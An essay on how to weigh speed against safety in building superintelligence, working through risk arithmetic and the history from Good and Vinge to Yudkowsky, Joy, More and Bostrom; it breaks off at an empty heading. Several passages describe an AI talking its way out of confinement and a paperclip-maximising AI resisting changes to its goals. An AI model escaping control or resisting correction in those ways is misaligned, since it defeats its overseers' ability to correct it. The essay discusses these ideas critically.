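# Speed versus safety on the way to superintelligence

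## What is traded when superintelligence comes sooner

Superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at practically all cognitive tasks, from scientific research to strategy and persuasion. It could cure diseases, perhaps including ageing, and protect humanity against other dangers, but it could also kill everyone or permanently end human control. The debate over speed and safety is about how much risk of catastrophe people should accept to get the benefits sooner, and which routes and speeds of development are acceptable at all.

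Definitions of superintelligence vary. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the term for a system more capable than large organisations of people, which is a higher standard than outperforming any single expert. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a lower standard that many of the largest AI organisations now aim to reach within the next decade.

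Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. It is fast if it lasts days to months, and slow if it lasts years or decades. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) describes fast takeoff, also called a hard takeoff or an intelligence explosion, as a rupture in history, and slow or soft takeoff as an incremental process that yields fairly stable machines. In a 2014 survey reported in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022), the median expert gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level machines within two years, and a 75% chance within thirty. More recently, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that at full speed AI would need about a year and a half to go from automating all software engineering to dominating top experts at virtually every cognitive task. That estimate, which is on the border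 between fast and slow, is the basis for an economic model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026).

Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. They multiply growth of roughly 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from more spending and 3 times from more efficient algorithms, then round down. It is uncertain how much capability a tenfold increase adds. If each new ability takes exponentially more compute, progress will stay gradual. But if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, progress could accelerate until some bottleneck slows it, and nobody knows where the bottlenecks lie.

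An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term along these lines in *Existential Risks* (2002). A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible, but it would not count because humanity could eventually recover. An AI that left people alive but permanently shut them out of every important decision plausibly would count.

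### Lives lost by waiting, time lost by hurrying

*How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, since updated) puts the world's deaths at 63 million for 2025, or about 172,600 a day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses the round figure of 170,000 a day and argues that forgoing superintelligence is not a safe baseline, because these deaths would continue, as would the danger from pandemics, war and future technologies.

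Delaying superintelligence means losing the benefits it would have brought in the meantime, chiefly the lives it would have saved. Suppose it could eventually prevent half of all deaths, and its launch had an 80% chance of going well. A year's delay would then mean about 25 million more deaths (63 million deaths a year × 0.5 × 0.8). Slow clinical trials would not remove this loss, because if cures reach patients ten years after launch, launching a year later still delays them by a year. The size of the loss depends more on the share of deaths that superintelligence could prevent. Bostrom expects it to cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health, but Genewein and colleagues warn that even a superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing.

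The sooner superintelligence comes, the less time there is to prepare for it. Researchers do not yet know how to ensure that a system more capable than its makers will do what they intend. This is called the alignment, or control, problem. Bostrom (2017) adds in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that a faster schedule leaves less time for institutions and international coordination to improve.

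Estimates of the danger vary widely. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about 10%, assuming people would work hard to prevent it. McAleese guessed 50% if superintelligence had arrived in 2022, when little safety research had been done. The AI Futures Project uses 75% for a full-speed takeoff in a worked example. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of disaster. These are answers to somewhat different questions, and all are judgements, since there are no past superintelligences to count from.

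Extra time before superintelligence helps only if people use it well. Safety progress is the rate at which research lowers the chance that launching a given AI causes catastrophe. McAleese guesses that this rate is about one percentage point a year. Gan, writing four years later, points out that nobody has measured it.

### State risk and step risk

Waiting affects state risk and step risk differently. State risk accumulates with the time one spends in a dangerous situation. The encyclopaedia entry *State vs. step risk* gives the example of a large asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes with making a transition, however long one waits first, and the launch of a superintelligence is the standard example. Knowing that a danger is a step risk does not settle whether to wait, because the risk may grow or shrink in the meantime.

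In an invented example, civilisation faces a background risk of 0.2% a year from everything other than AI. Launching a superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, and ten years of safety work would cut that to 10%. A successful launch would end the background risk.

If people launch today, the total risk is 20%. If they wait ten years, civilisation has a 0.998^10, or 0.980, probability of surviving the decade and then a 0.9 probability of surviving the launch. Its probability of surviving both is 0.882, so the total risk is 11.8%. Waiting adds about two percentage points of state risk, from the decade itself, and removes ten points of step risk, from the launch.

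If the background risk is instead 2% a year and everything else stays the same, the chance of getting through the decade drops to 0.817, the chance of getting through both dangers drops to 0.735, and the total risk of waiting rises to 26.5%. Launching today, at 20%, is then safer, as it is whenever the background risk exceeds about 1.2% a year. Launching today can also be safer when safety work makes little progress. If the background risk is 0.2% a year but ten years of work lowers the launch risk only to 19%, the total risk of waiting is 20.6%.

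Available estimates suggest that the real world is closer to the version in which waiting is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that puts the risk of human extinction from natural causes below one in 870,000 a year. For man-made dangers, McAleese uses Ord's estimates of the risk over a century, which are about one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change and one in 30 for engineered pandemics. Adding other new and unforeseen technologies brings the non-AI total to roughly 8% a century, or about 0.08% a year if spread evenly. That is far below the level at which the example's conclusion reverses. On these figures, waiting lowers total risk as long as safety work reduces AI risk by anything close to one percentage point a year.

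That result depends partly on the assumption that risk is spread evenly over the century. McAleese treats dangerous new technologies as step risks in their own right, and a few bad years could hold most of the century's danger. An aligned superintelligence that arrived before those years might help humanity survive them. Bostrom's 2026 paper also suggests that AI systems just short of human level could spread the means to make bioweapons or set off a major war. Waiting would then become more dangerous just when people most want to use the extra time.

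Trammell and Aschenbrenner take the case against slowness further. In their simplest model, the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology. A civilisation that stops at a dangerous level faces the same danger every year and eventually succumbs, while one that moves through quickly spends less time exposed. But this result applies to speeding up all technology together, and speed helps only if safer levels lie ahead. The alternative is differential technological development, which speeds up protective technologies, such as vaccines, and slows dangerous ones, such as tools for engineering pathogens. If governments could hold back the other dangerous technologies along with AI, a delay would add less background risk.

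In Gan's model, AI development carries both state risk, which accumulates each month a powerful system is in use, and step risk, which comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing down spreads the same gain in capability over more months, which by itself adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. The case for going slowly therefore depends on the safety research done in the extra months. Gan also gives the rule for converting a monthly hazard into a total probability. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%, slightly less than 12% because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if none has happened before.

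### Whose interests count

So far the only measure of success has been whether civilisation survives. That suits the impersonal view, which counts the lives of all possible future people. On this view, a delay of a few decades matters little compared with an existential catastrophe, which would prevent every later generation from existing. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Delay is serious on this view because many of those people will die before superintelligence arrives.

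In the same invented case, suppose that delaying the launch another twenty years for safety work cuts the launch risk from 10% to 5%, while the background risk stays at 0.2% a year. In 2025, 63 million people died out of a population of about 8.2 billion, so ordinary causes kill about 0.77% of people a year.

| Launch | Launch risk | Chance that civilisation gets through | Chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch |
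|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| In 10 years | 10% | 88% | 82% |
| In 30 years | 5% | 89% | 71% |

Someone who takes the impersonal view prefers a launch in thirty years to a launch today, by 89% to 80%. Someone who takes the person-affecting view prefers a launch today, by 80% to 71%. The two can accept every number in the table and still disagree, and no further research on AI would settle their disagreement.

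The last column is crude. It makes waiting look worse than it is by ignoring the value of the years people live before the launch, and better than it is by ignoring that today's population will die at a rising rate as it ages. Even so, a ten-year wait narrowly beats launching at once, so a person-affecting view does not always favour the earliest date. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes that people with person-affecting views should grow more cautious once existing people have a reasonable chance of much longer lives without superintelligence. If medicine cut the death rate by nine-tenths tomorrow, the figures in the last column would be 80%, 88% and 87%, and the two views would nearly agree.

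### Date, route and the speed of the last stage

People who discuss going faster or slower often conflate three choices: when to build superintelligence, which route to take, and how fast to go through the last stage.

The date superintelligence arrives determines how much safety work comes first and how many people die in the meantime. A later date may also make the takeoff more abrupt by creating what researchers call an overhang, which is unused computing power or methods that would let AI advance quickly once development begins or resumes. If chips keep getting cheaper while work on AI stands still, for example, whoever restarts it can afford far more computing power. *Superintelligence 27* lists possible harms of a faster takeoff, including less opportunity to respond and a better chance for small projects that care less about safety. How much delay would speed up the takeoff is disputed.

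The route to superintelligence is the kind of technology that produces it. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI: making present systems bigger, finding a new paradigm, combining many AI systems into collectives, and letting AI improve AI. Several of these could happen at once. Whole brain emulation, which would run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, was more prominent in older discussions. Emulations might have the advantage of inheriting human values, but research on them might produce brain-inspired AI first, and even if emulation succeeded, a second transition from emulations to AI could follow.

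The last stage begins when systems at or near human level exist. Bostrom's 2026 paper distinguishes the time before that point from any deliberate pause after it, because researchers can learn things from the actual system that they could not learn from its predecessors. Someone can therefore consistently want to reach human-level AI early and then go slowly. Slowing down is now called pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of the most advanced AI systems grow. The 2026 proposals apply it mostly to this stage.

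Rivals are the most important factor in this trade-off. In a 2017 article, Bostrom imagines that a control method takes six months of extra work after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still be first, but one with a three-month lead could lose to a less careful competitor by doing it. So of two people who both support "a pause", one may want to stop building now, while the other wants to build up a lead quickly and use it for safety work at the end.

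The history comes first. It begins with I. J. Good's 1965 essay and the early transhumanists who wanted speed, some of whom later changed their minds, and continues to the arguments over lost future lives, takeoff and which route to superintelligence to take. The next topics are the models of acceptable risk, the dispute over whether starting earlier makes takeoff slower, and the public calls to pause or accelerate. Bostrom's 2026 calculation of when to launch and that year's pacing proposals follow, and they raise the practical problem of whether regulators can cap both risk and delay. The last topic is what the arguments and evidence support.

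## The early transhumanist case for speed, 1965 to 2000

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good, opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good, who broke German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, meant a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

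Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who repeat this passage often leave out its ending, where Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is strange because people would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and they could trust its advice only if it was already fairly well behaved. Good (1959) had already written, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that the explosion could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

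Barrat thinks the Cold War explains Good's hurry. Good had seen computing machines help defeat one mortal threat, and the nuclear arms race looked like another. Good also thought the machine would be affordable, because once anyone could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, one that cost twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent.

Good later changed his mind. In 1998 he received an award for computer pioneers and submitted a short third-person biography, which nobody read out at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy from Good's longtime assistant. In it Good recalls the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and suspects that "survival" should now be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. A few sentences in an unpublished note are thin evidence of a worked-out position. They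 do not retract his prediction of an intelligence explosion, but he seems to have lost hope that people could meet the condition he had attached to it.

### Vinge on bans, confinement and amplified humans

Good had expected the machine before the end of the twentieth century. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave a later forecast at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity, a point beyond which existing models of the future stop working. He admitted in the same paper that he would sometimes be more comfortable watching the Singularity from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

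Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the Singularity if it was possible at all, but he was not calling for speed. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. This is a good reason to expect one country's ban to fail, but a weaker reason to expect a ban to fail if every capable country enforces it. Vinge offers little on that second case beyond the assertion that progress would continue even if all governments were in deadly fear of it. Even a temporary ban could be useful if researchers spent the extra years on safety.

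Vinge was just as doubtful about controlling the result. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had suggested physically confining superhuman machines or building rules into them. Vinge argued against confinement by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would get a year of thought for every 32 seconds of the captors' time, and would sooner or later come up with "helpful advice" that also led to escape. As for built-in rules, Vinge believed that any strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would prefer the unrestricted machines despite the danger.

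Vinge pointed out that a Singularity could also come from intelligence amplification, in which people become superhumanly intelligent through computer networks, better interfaces or direct links to the brain. He expected this to be easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. His suggested projects included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and brain interfaces for stroke patients.

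Vinge reported that he had hoped to show amplification was safer than building a mind from scratch and could not, though readers sometimes think he made that claim. One of his reviewers objected that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Humans have also evolved to treat competition as deadly, and Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". He argued only that people should consider amplification, since it might give them more options.

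### The Extropians and the fastest route

Transhumanists believe that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. In 1988 Max More and Tom Morrow started a transhumanist magazine called *Extropy*, a word invented as the opposite of entropy, and an email list followed in 1991. The list's members, known as Extropians, included the economist Robin Hanson and Nick Bostrom, and in September 1998 they spent two weeks debating Vinge's Singularity. Their politics were mostly libertarian. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) traces the movement's outlook from engineering through libertarian science fiction to "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", and says that its members most despised people who try to suppress technology.

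Eliezer Yudkowsky was the list's most insistent advocate of speed. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 post to the list, he recalled reading a sentence by Vinge in a library book and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life. He was seventeen when he announced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* to the list. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) summed up the essay's practical advice, which he called the interim meaning of life, as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

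The essay went through revisions. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) reproduced its opening argument nine years later. In that version, the argument starts from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years. Suppose each doubling takes two years of researchers' work. Once AIs as fast as humans do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time the speed would be infinite. Yudkowsky derived a date of 2021 from hardware trends and added that he would like it sooner. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published a similar argument in 1985.

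The sum is four years only if every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each takes twice as much thought as the one before, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and each doubling still takes two years. Factories and experiments also may not speed up along with the designers. In December 1996, a list member asked in the exchange *Re: Singularity-worship* how Yudkowsky could be so sure that the curve would not level off.

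Over the next few years Yudkowsky turned the slogan into a strategy. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* credits Mark Plus with coining "Singularitarian", which Yudkowsky narrowed to mean someone who acts to bring about the Singularity. He set out his plan for doing so in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999). Version 1.0.10 of the *Plan* and version 1.0.2 of the *Principles* are revisions from April 2001, so some passages, especially those on "Friendly AI", were probably written after 2000.

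The *Plan* is about beating a deadline. Yudkowsky used "nanotechnology" to mean machines that build things atom by atom, including weapons and copies of themselves. He estimated when each important technology would arrive if work continued at its current rate and none of the others came first.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010, perhaps earlier |
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 |
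| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that join mind and computer | 2020 |
| People whose brains were enhanced in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading (whole brain emulation) | 2040 |

The two documents together give an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. Humanity cannot stay as it is. Sooner or later someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and people can only influence which comes first.
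2. On current trends nanotechnology arrives before AI. A short worldwide war follows, which may kill everyone.
3. Banning nanotechnology would not help, because rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead.
4. AI can still win the race, since it is fairly easy to speed up with money and programmers. Uploading is too far behind.
5. A superintelligence could prevent the catastrophe, and a mind can have a conscience, which a weapon cannot.
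6. Delay would leave the next generation facing the same options. Meanwhile, 150,000 people die every day.
7. People should therefore build AI as fast as they can, without being picky about what kind of Singularity they get.

Yudkowsky set a target of 2010, and preferably 2005, for what he called a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself. He planned for volunteers to write the core as open-source software, and expected companies to pay for the rest because early versions would help programmers write and debug code. That prediction has proved more accurate than his dates. He estimated that he would need about $100,000 to start, with $300,000 in reserve to keep the project going for three years.

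Yudkowsky's plan left little room for political control. He wanted the engineers to settle the deepest questions about the AI, not a government, a popular vote or even the board of his own institute. He thought supporters should resist attempts to regulate AI and evade any that succeeded, if necessary by moving the work to Australia or China. If nanotechnology came before AI, he thought the best response would be to exploit what was later called an overhang, by having a cruder seed AI already designed and ready to run on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible.

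Yudkowsky also put speed ahead of the choice of route that had troubled Vinge. He argued that even if minds that began as human would be kinder than minds that began as software, sabotaging AI to help uploading would be a mistake, because fighting between the two camps would delay both technologies and make a nanotechnological war more likely.

### Which premise carries the argument

The *Plan* includes a general method for such choices, which is to multiply the probability of each future by its value and take the action with the highest total. In Yudkowsky's illustration, one action leads to nanotechnological war with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with a probability of 50%. Another lowers these figures to 20% and 45%. He gives no values, but if the Singularity counts as +1, every other peaceful future as 0, and war as −v, the actions are worth 0.50 − 0.30v and 0.45 − 0.20v,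 and the more cautious one is better whenever v is above 0.5. The method therefore does not favour speed by itself, since anyone who thinks the war would be at least as bad as the Singularity would be good should accept a lower chance of the Singularity to make war less likely.

How much extra AI risk is worth taking depends on how likely nanotechnology is to kill everyone first. Let n be the chance that it does so before a slow AI project finishes, r the chance that a rushed AI kills everyone, and s the chance that a slowly built one does. Rushing gives the better odds of survival when r is less than n + (1 − n)s. If n is 30% and s is 10%, rushing is better as long as r is below 37%. If n is only 5%, the limit drops to 14.5%. A reader who thinks the fear of nanotechnology is exaggerated will therefore tolerate much less AI risk.

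But suppose that extra time does not make AI any safer, so that r and s are equal. Rushing is then better for any value of n above zero, even if AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, because no gain in safety offsets the daily deaths during a delay. The argument depends most on this assumption, which appears in the sixth step as the claim that delay would not change the options. In the terms of the previous section, it sets safety progress at zero.

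Yudkowsky based the assumption on a belief about intelligence and morality. In the revised *Principles*, he recalls once being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical" and that the ethics would take the form of kindness and love. If a sufficiently intelligent mind finds the right morality by itself, safety research is unnecessary, and an AI built in a hurry is as good as one built carefully. By the time of the revision, he still thought intelligence and ethics were probably linked, but he considered it unknown whether the ethics would take the form of kindness. He later dropped the premise and put safety before speed.

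Without the nanotechnology premise, the deaths support only a modest amount of haste. At 150,000 a day, about 55 million people died each year, or 0.9% of the six billion then alive. Even if superintelligence ended all death at once, and only people already alive counted, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point. The nanotechnology forecast was wrong. No self-copying weapons of the kind Yudkowsky feared had appeared by 2010, and none have since. A project that cut corners to meet that deadline would have taken the extra risk needlessly.

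Yudkowsky had another argument, which did not depend on any forecast. He thought that people might reasonably build superintelligence even if it was certain to exterminate humanity, himself included, because dying in the creation of something better seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. This fits the view in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky 1999) that the role of a technological species is to become or create its successors. Someone who accepts that view has little reason to slow down. It is hard to see why anyone else should accept the argument, and it is incompatible with the person-affecting case for speed.

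### Joy's relinquishment and the replies

The *Principles* oppose slowing nanotechnology despite its dangers, and give two reasons besides the fear of rogue states. The first is that for every person who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, there is probably another who feels the reverse, and if each tries to suppress the other's technology, both lose to less thoughtful organisations. The second is that politicians who learned to regulate nanotechnology would soon regulate AI too. Yudkowsky was willing to restrict the spread of dangerous technologies once they existed, as governments do with nuclear weapons, but not their development. He thus accepted only one half of what Bostrom would call differential technological development, speeding up protective technology.

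Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued for restraint in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which *Wired* magazine published in April 2000. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large installations, but these technologies would mostly require knowledge, so small groups or even individuals might use them. Their products could also copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could spread very far. Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

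Joy's precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before the international ban of 1972. He wanted similar agreements for the new technologies, with inspections to verify them, and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction. The precedent also supports his critics, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards. However, the treaty lacked the inspections Joy proposed.

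The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real but objected that the three technologies grow out of thousands of small, useful advances in medicine, materials and computing. Stopping them would mean stopping nearly all technical progress, which he thought only a totalitarian state could do. Even then, he argued, the least responsible people would continue the work underground, and defenders would lack the tools to respond. He accepted narrow prohibitions, such as a ban on nanomachines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

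Kurzweil's favourite evidence that defences can keep up was the computer virus. Programmers had released self-copying software into the world's networks, and others had kept the damage tolerable without a general halt to computing. The example is fair, but those defenders learned from many attacks that did limited harm. Defenders against a weapon or an AI that could kill everyone might die in the first failure, before they could learn from it.

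More's reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), put more weight on the harm of delay. He argued that relinquishment could not work, because some countries and groups would carry on regardless, and that it would be wrong even if it could, because it would deny people cures for disease and ageing. The essay made the Extropian case for speed without the nanotechnology deadline or Yudkowsky's willingness to see humanity replaced.

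In 2004 More turned this attitude into a policy rule, the Proactionary Principle. He meant it to answer the precautionary principle, which in its common form calls for protective measures against a serious threat even before science has fully established cause and effect. More started from the freedom to innovate and put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. He argued that they should rely on the available science instead of popular fears, keep any measure in proportion to the likely harm, and count what people lose when a restriction stops or delays a useful technology.

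That last demand is hard to fault, since a regulator who counts only the harms of acting will always find reasons to wait. The burden of proof is more of a problem. Before anyone has built a superintelligence, nobody can prove whether it would be dangerous or safe, so whoever carries the burden loses the argument. More also told decision-makers to put immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible harms before temporary ones. In 2004 human extinction through AI looked distant and uncertain, which would put it low on the list, but it would also be irreversible, which would put it high. The principle includes no rule for weighing these considerations against each other.

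## How some early advocates of speed came to put safety first, 2000 to 2012

In 2000 Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build a superintelligence as early as possible. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that nobody, including him, should build one before knowing it would be safe. The institute followed him, and by 2010 its researchers were doing no practical work on building AI. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky says he spent several years as an accelerationist before recognising that alignment "didn't come free".

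The fullest account of the change is a series of posts that Yudkowsky wrote in 2008. They have the usual problems of a convert's memoirs. He could hardly bear to reread his old writing and was unsure of the order of events, and one commenter, also working from memory, placed the main change about a year earlier than Yudkowsky did.

### The premise he gave up

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls growing up believing that people who warned about technology were nearly always wrong, like the opponents of smallpox vaccination and anaesthesia. In 2008 he still thought history largely supported that view. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents about 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000. A commenter objected that the estimate leaves out the worthless drugs that nobody tries to sell because the regulator exists.

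In 1997 or 1998 he argued with fellow enthusiasts who expected defence against nanotechnology to be easy, and noticed that the technology could wipe out humanity. He already wanted to build AI at full speed, and the race against nanotechnology only gave him another reason to do so.

His beliefs about morality kept him from extending the worry to AI itself. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructs his 1997 argument. Either some outcomes really are better than others, or life is meaningless and every outcome is worth the same. In the second case nothing anyone does matters, so that possibility cannot count for or against any action, and people should act as if some outcomes are better. Philosophers have failed for 2,500 years to establish which outcomes those are, so people need a superintelligence to find out. Anyone who objects that it might exterminate humanity must believe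 either that extermination would be right, or that nothing is right, in which case there is no reason not to build it.

The step about meaninglessness is fine, since a possibility that gives every option the same value can't affect which option is best. But the reply to the objector overlooks the possibility that some outcomes really are better and the superintelligence doesn't care. Yudkowsky had assumed that whatever makes an action right would compel any mind that understood it, but a fraudster can understand exactly why fraud is wrong and still commit it.

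### From precaution to precondition

Yudkowsky's 2001 technical document *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out a design for an AI with benevolent goals, which he called a Friendly AI. One of its main ideas was that the AI should treat its goals as uncertain. It would take its programmers' instructions as evidence of what they intended, so that it could help correct their mistakes instead of carrying out a badly worded order.

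In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky says that in 2001 he recommended Friendliness "just to be sure". He thought that if one design might turn out badly and another would certainly be Friendly, people should choose the second. He was not yet convinced that a superintelligence could have a worthless goal, such as turning everything within reach into paperclips.

A science-fiction story that Yudkowsky never finished helped to convince him. In it, a physical effect brought about certain outcomes without any intelligence. Like human thought and natural selection, the effect narrowed the range of possible futures, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process. He now pictured an AI as a model that predicts the results of each action, joined to a utility function, which is a rule for scoring those results. The AI takes the action with the highest score. People who picture an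 AI as a kind of person naturally ask whether it would be wise enough to give up a bad goal, but nothing in this machine checks whether the scoring rule is a good one.

He looked again at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have killed everyone. As far as the design made sense at all, it would have filled the reachable universe with general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

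Without the premise that intelligence brings good goals, the argument for speed turns round:

1. A superintelligence steers the world towards whatever its goals favour.
2. More intelligence makes it better at steering but does not improve the goals.
3. Most goals that programmers could write down leave out things people need in order to live, and a machine pursuing them would use up the same matter and energy.
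4. An AI built before anyone knows how to specify its goals will therefore probably kill everyone.
5. Building that AI early saves nobody from disease or nanotechnology, because the same people die anyway.
6. Research on goals can change the outcome, so delay now gains something.

The case for rushing to build AI before nanotechnology also weakens if a rushed AI has a 95% chance of killing everyone. Rushing then gives a 5% chance of survival, while waiting gives 63%, using the earlier figures of 30% for the danger from nanotechnology and 10% for a slowly built AI. Even if the danger from nanotechnology were 90%, waiting would still give a better chance, 9%.

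Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates the final break with his earlier thinking to late 2002, when he realised that he had to stop and admit that he did not know how to build a safe AI. His new rule was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

The rule forbids some launches that the arithmetic would support. A choice between 5% and 63% is a good reason to wait, but the same arithmetic favours launching once safety progress falls behind the other risks. Yudkowsky no longer trusted such calculations from people who did not understand the problem. In 1997 he had argued carefully for accepting the risk without any way of knowing how large it was.

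Yudkowsky's change of mind is only weak evidence that his new position was right. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical essay from 2022, argues that he made dramatic and apparently overconfident predictions at every stage of his career. The case for caution has to rest on the claim that intelligence does not bring good goals, which other people can examine for themselves.

### Whether a careful project could finish first

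Much of the early argument over Friendly AI took place on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky started in 2000. In 2002 Nathan Russell, a member of the list, doubted Vinge's suggestion that an AI could talk its way out of confinement. Yudkowsky played the AI in a private text conversation with Russell, who agreed to let him out. A second volunteer did the same. These games prove little about real AI, because Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret and lost some later games. But they made confinement look less reliable as a substitute for good goals.

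He was also willing to consider routes other than AI. In a December 2002 message, he wrote that he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, if someone would provide at least $100 million a year and solve the legal problems with the American drug regulator. Nobody was offering the money, and computers were getting faster in the meantime.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, criticised the new strategy in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that people who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. He also expected the problem to take longer than building a powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would lose the race. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that there is no point in arriving sooner unless you know that your plan leads somewhere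 good. Yudkowsky added that Friendliness determines which AI designs are usable, so engineers cannot attach it to a finished AI. Legg was not persuaded, and thought that a small group working on a harder version of the problem with fewer permitted methods would probably have no effect on the future.

How much Legg's objection matters depends on how dangerous careless AI is. The comparison here assumes that a careless project wins whenever the careful one loses, and takes its other figures from the nanotechnology example. If careless AI has a 95% chance of killing everyone, careful work is better than rushing as long as it has about a 3% chance of finishing first. If that risk is 50%, careful work needs a 54% chance of finishing first, which few small groups could claim.

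Yudkowsky defended putting safety first in more detail in a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He argued that the theory of Friendly AI would take years to develop and that people might get little warning before they needed it. He also thought that AI would probably make a sharp jump in intelligence at some point, which he and Hanson debated at length later that year. In his view, a safety method therefore could not depend on programmers being able to watch, correct or reward an AI against its will. He warned against neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI systems, because nobody can see how they reach their decisions.

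### Bostrom's case for haste with care

Bostrom agreed that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but he still saw a reason to hurry. In his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips, and which turned first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. It would resist any attempt to change its goal, because a different goal would mean fewer paperclips. The makers of a superintelligence would therefore have to give it the right goals at the start. The same resistance would help protect a good goal, since a machine that wanted to help people would not want to lose that goal.

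Like Yudkowsky in the *Plan*, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, because humanity would then have to survive only one of the two dangers unaided. If each carried a 20% risk, humanity's chance of survival would be 64% with nanotechnology first (0.8 × 0.8) and 80% with superintelligence first. Bostrom concluded that people would probably minimise the total risk by building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

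Care takes time, and the paper gives no rule for choosing between care and speed. In the same example, suppose that waiting lets nanotechnology come first but cuts the risk from superintelligence from 20% to 5%. The chance of surviving both is then 76%, slightly worse than the 80% chance with haste. But if a hasty superintelligence would carry a 40% risk, haste gives only a 60% chance and waiting is better. The path Bostrom would accept therefore depends on how much safer a later superintelligence would be, whereas Yudkowsky's rule requires safety before any launch.

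### Goertzel's case for learning by building

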